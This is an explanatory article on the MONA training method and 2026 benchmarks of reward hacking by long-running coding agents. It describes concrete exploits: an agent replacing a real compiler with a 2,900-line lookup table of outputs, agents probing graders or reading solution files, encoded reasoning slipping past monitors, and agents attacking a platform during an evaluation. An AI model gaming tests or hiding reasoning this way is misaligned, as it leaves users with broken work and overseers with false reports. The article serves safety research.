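Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent will also, almost by definition, often earn less observed reward than an agent trained with ordinary RL on the same feedback. In the coding experiment, the MONA agent wrote the better programs, but only the reliable tests kept out of training showed this. A company without such tests could easily compare the two agents by their training rewards and choose the one that had learned to cheat.

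Producing the approval also costs money. MONA generally needs a judgment of every step, whereas outcome RL can use one score for a whole episode. Filan suggested that MONA might make training cheaper because the program does less calculation to pass rewards back through an episode. Lindner agreed about the calculation but pointed out that the approval feedback is expensive to produce.

If the overseer is an AI system, a designer could let it choose the actions instead of training an agent with MONA. A reader of the blog post asked how the two approaches would compare and described three things the agent might learn. The agent might choose what the overseer would have chosen, choose useless actions that impress the overseer, or find good actions that the overseer would not have thought of. Training is worthwhile only in the last case.

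One of the paper's authors answered that the two language tasks looked like the last case. The agent and its overseer were copies of the same model, so the agent's score at the start of training is a rough measure of what the overseer could have done alone, and the ground-truth score rose from there. The author conceded that this comparison doesn't quite work for the coding task, because the researchers had told the agent, but not the overseer, to program badly.

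The agent also received a measured reward in the last step of each task, for passing tests or making the right loan decision, so the improvement didn't come from approval alone. The tasks show that a MONA agent can become better than the model that oversees it, but not how much it can learn over many steps when approval is the only feedback.

Lindner thought MONA could produce significantly superhuman systems, good enough to do things like automate AI alignment research, and so provide many of the benefits with much less of the risk. He did not claim that it would match a successful run of outcome RL with a well-specified reward, and he said it was very hard to estimate how capable the systems would eventually become.

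### When its authors would use it

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train their current systems with MONA. They said the systems were too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, for MONA to be worthwhile. They thought developers could probably detect and patch reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm. Shah wrote in a comment on the blog post that there wasn't "much serious reward hacking going on at all", let alone the multi-step kind, so developers probably didn't want to use MONA.

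He wrote this in reply to a reader who asked why companies hadn't already adopted the method if it worked. Shah, who works at one of them, said it was tricky to speculate about this publicly, but he thought he could still suggest ways for any leading AI laboratory to meet its goals better, and that none was close to being too competent for that. On this view, a lack of adoption would be weak evidence about whether the method works.

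The paper describes several circumstances that would change the advice:

- **The reward and the overseer are both unreliable.** MONA is most valuable when developers can't trust their measure of the outcome and also can't trust their ability to judge the steps that led to it.
- **Models become much more capable.** If models look able to copy themselves to other computers, Farquhar and colleagues say developers should presume that they will fail to detect or patch some important hacks. MONA may then be necessary, but it would not be sufficient.
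- **Even rare hidden failures are unacceptable.** A developer may care so much about one safety property that they need MONA earlier, if they don't trust their monitor to catch every violation.

The last of these could apply to an otherwise ordinary system. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. They conclude that developers who train a system on a reward from something like a monitor should not use the full horizon unless they can tolerate encoded reasoning. This advice applies to present systems too, since their loan experiment produced encoded information in a 2024 model.

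The conditions are hard to apply because some of them concern failures that nobody has seen. A developer can't count undetected hacks to find out whether they have become common enough to justify using MONA. The developer can only use indirect evidence, such as how often agents attempt hacks that people detect, how hard those hacks are to detect, and how much harm the agents could do.

### Evidence from long-running agents in 2026

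By 2026, developers were giving coding agents tasks that take hours. People can't read all the code these agents write, so they often rely on automated tests, much as in the MONA coding task. Two benchmarks measured how often the agents passed the tests without doing the task.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not further tests that combined those features in ways the instructions already required. The researchers used the difference between the two pass rates as a measure of reward hacking. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test checks them together.

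Every model tested passed nearly all the visible tests, but there were large differences on the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden test scores also grew with the size of the task. At the 90th percentile, which describes the worse runs, it increased by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of a reference program. The fit was loose ($R^2$ of 0.21), so length alone is a poor predictor of the result on any one task.

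In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a compiler. The agent ran the test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

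This is the same trick as in the MONA coding task, where a length penalty discouraged it. A similar penalty would probably have made the problem worse in the compiler case, because the fake compiler was much shorter than the real one. The penalty worked on small problems only because a list of ten answers is longer than a simple function.

Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most of the gap had other causes. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed when combined, and the weaker models did this more. Such failures are hard to distinguish from lack of skill, so the size of the gap overstates how often agents cheated in the ordinary sense. When the researchers patched the tests by letting the agents see tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

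Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, looked for exploits directly. They ran 13 combinations of models and agent software five times on each of 20 tasks, with time limits of two to ten hours, and examined all 1,300 runs with help from a language model. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one action that looked like an attempt to exploit the grading, such as probing the grader or reading a solution file. In 132 runs (10.2%), it submitted work that contained a clear exploit, but none of those runs earned any reward.

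The rates varied widely between models. Among those with 200 runs each, GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26.0% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. These differences may reflect training as well as ability. The figures describe models from earlier in 2026, and newer ones have since appeared.

Desai and colleagues found no successful exploits, which supports the claim that developers can still catch reward hacking, but preventing exploits took a lot of work. Before accepting a task, they had an agent try to cheat on it and revised the task if the agent succeeded. During the runs, they restricted network access on some tasks and checked for forbidden shortcuts. The audit could find only exploits that left a trace in the record or triggered a check, so the researchers treat their rates as lower bounds. An exploit that fooled both the grader and the audit would not appear in their figures.

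These results only partly fit the 2025 advice. Detection worked in a carefully defended benchmark, but hacking attempts were too common to conclude that serious reward hacking was rare. The premise that agents could do only limited damage has also become harder to defend. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation.

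None of this evidence shows that MONA would have helped. The two benchmarks tested finished agents and did not compare ways of training them. They also did not sort the exploits by number of steps, and the count would depend on where one drew the boundaries between steps. If the overseer judged the fake compiler only as a finished program, it would be a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent. If the overseer rated each stage, storing another compiler's outputs might earn low approval, but only if the overseer saw no good reason for it. An agent can collect such outputs honestly to check its own work, so the rating might depend on how the agent explained what it was doing.
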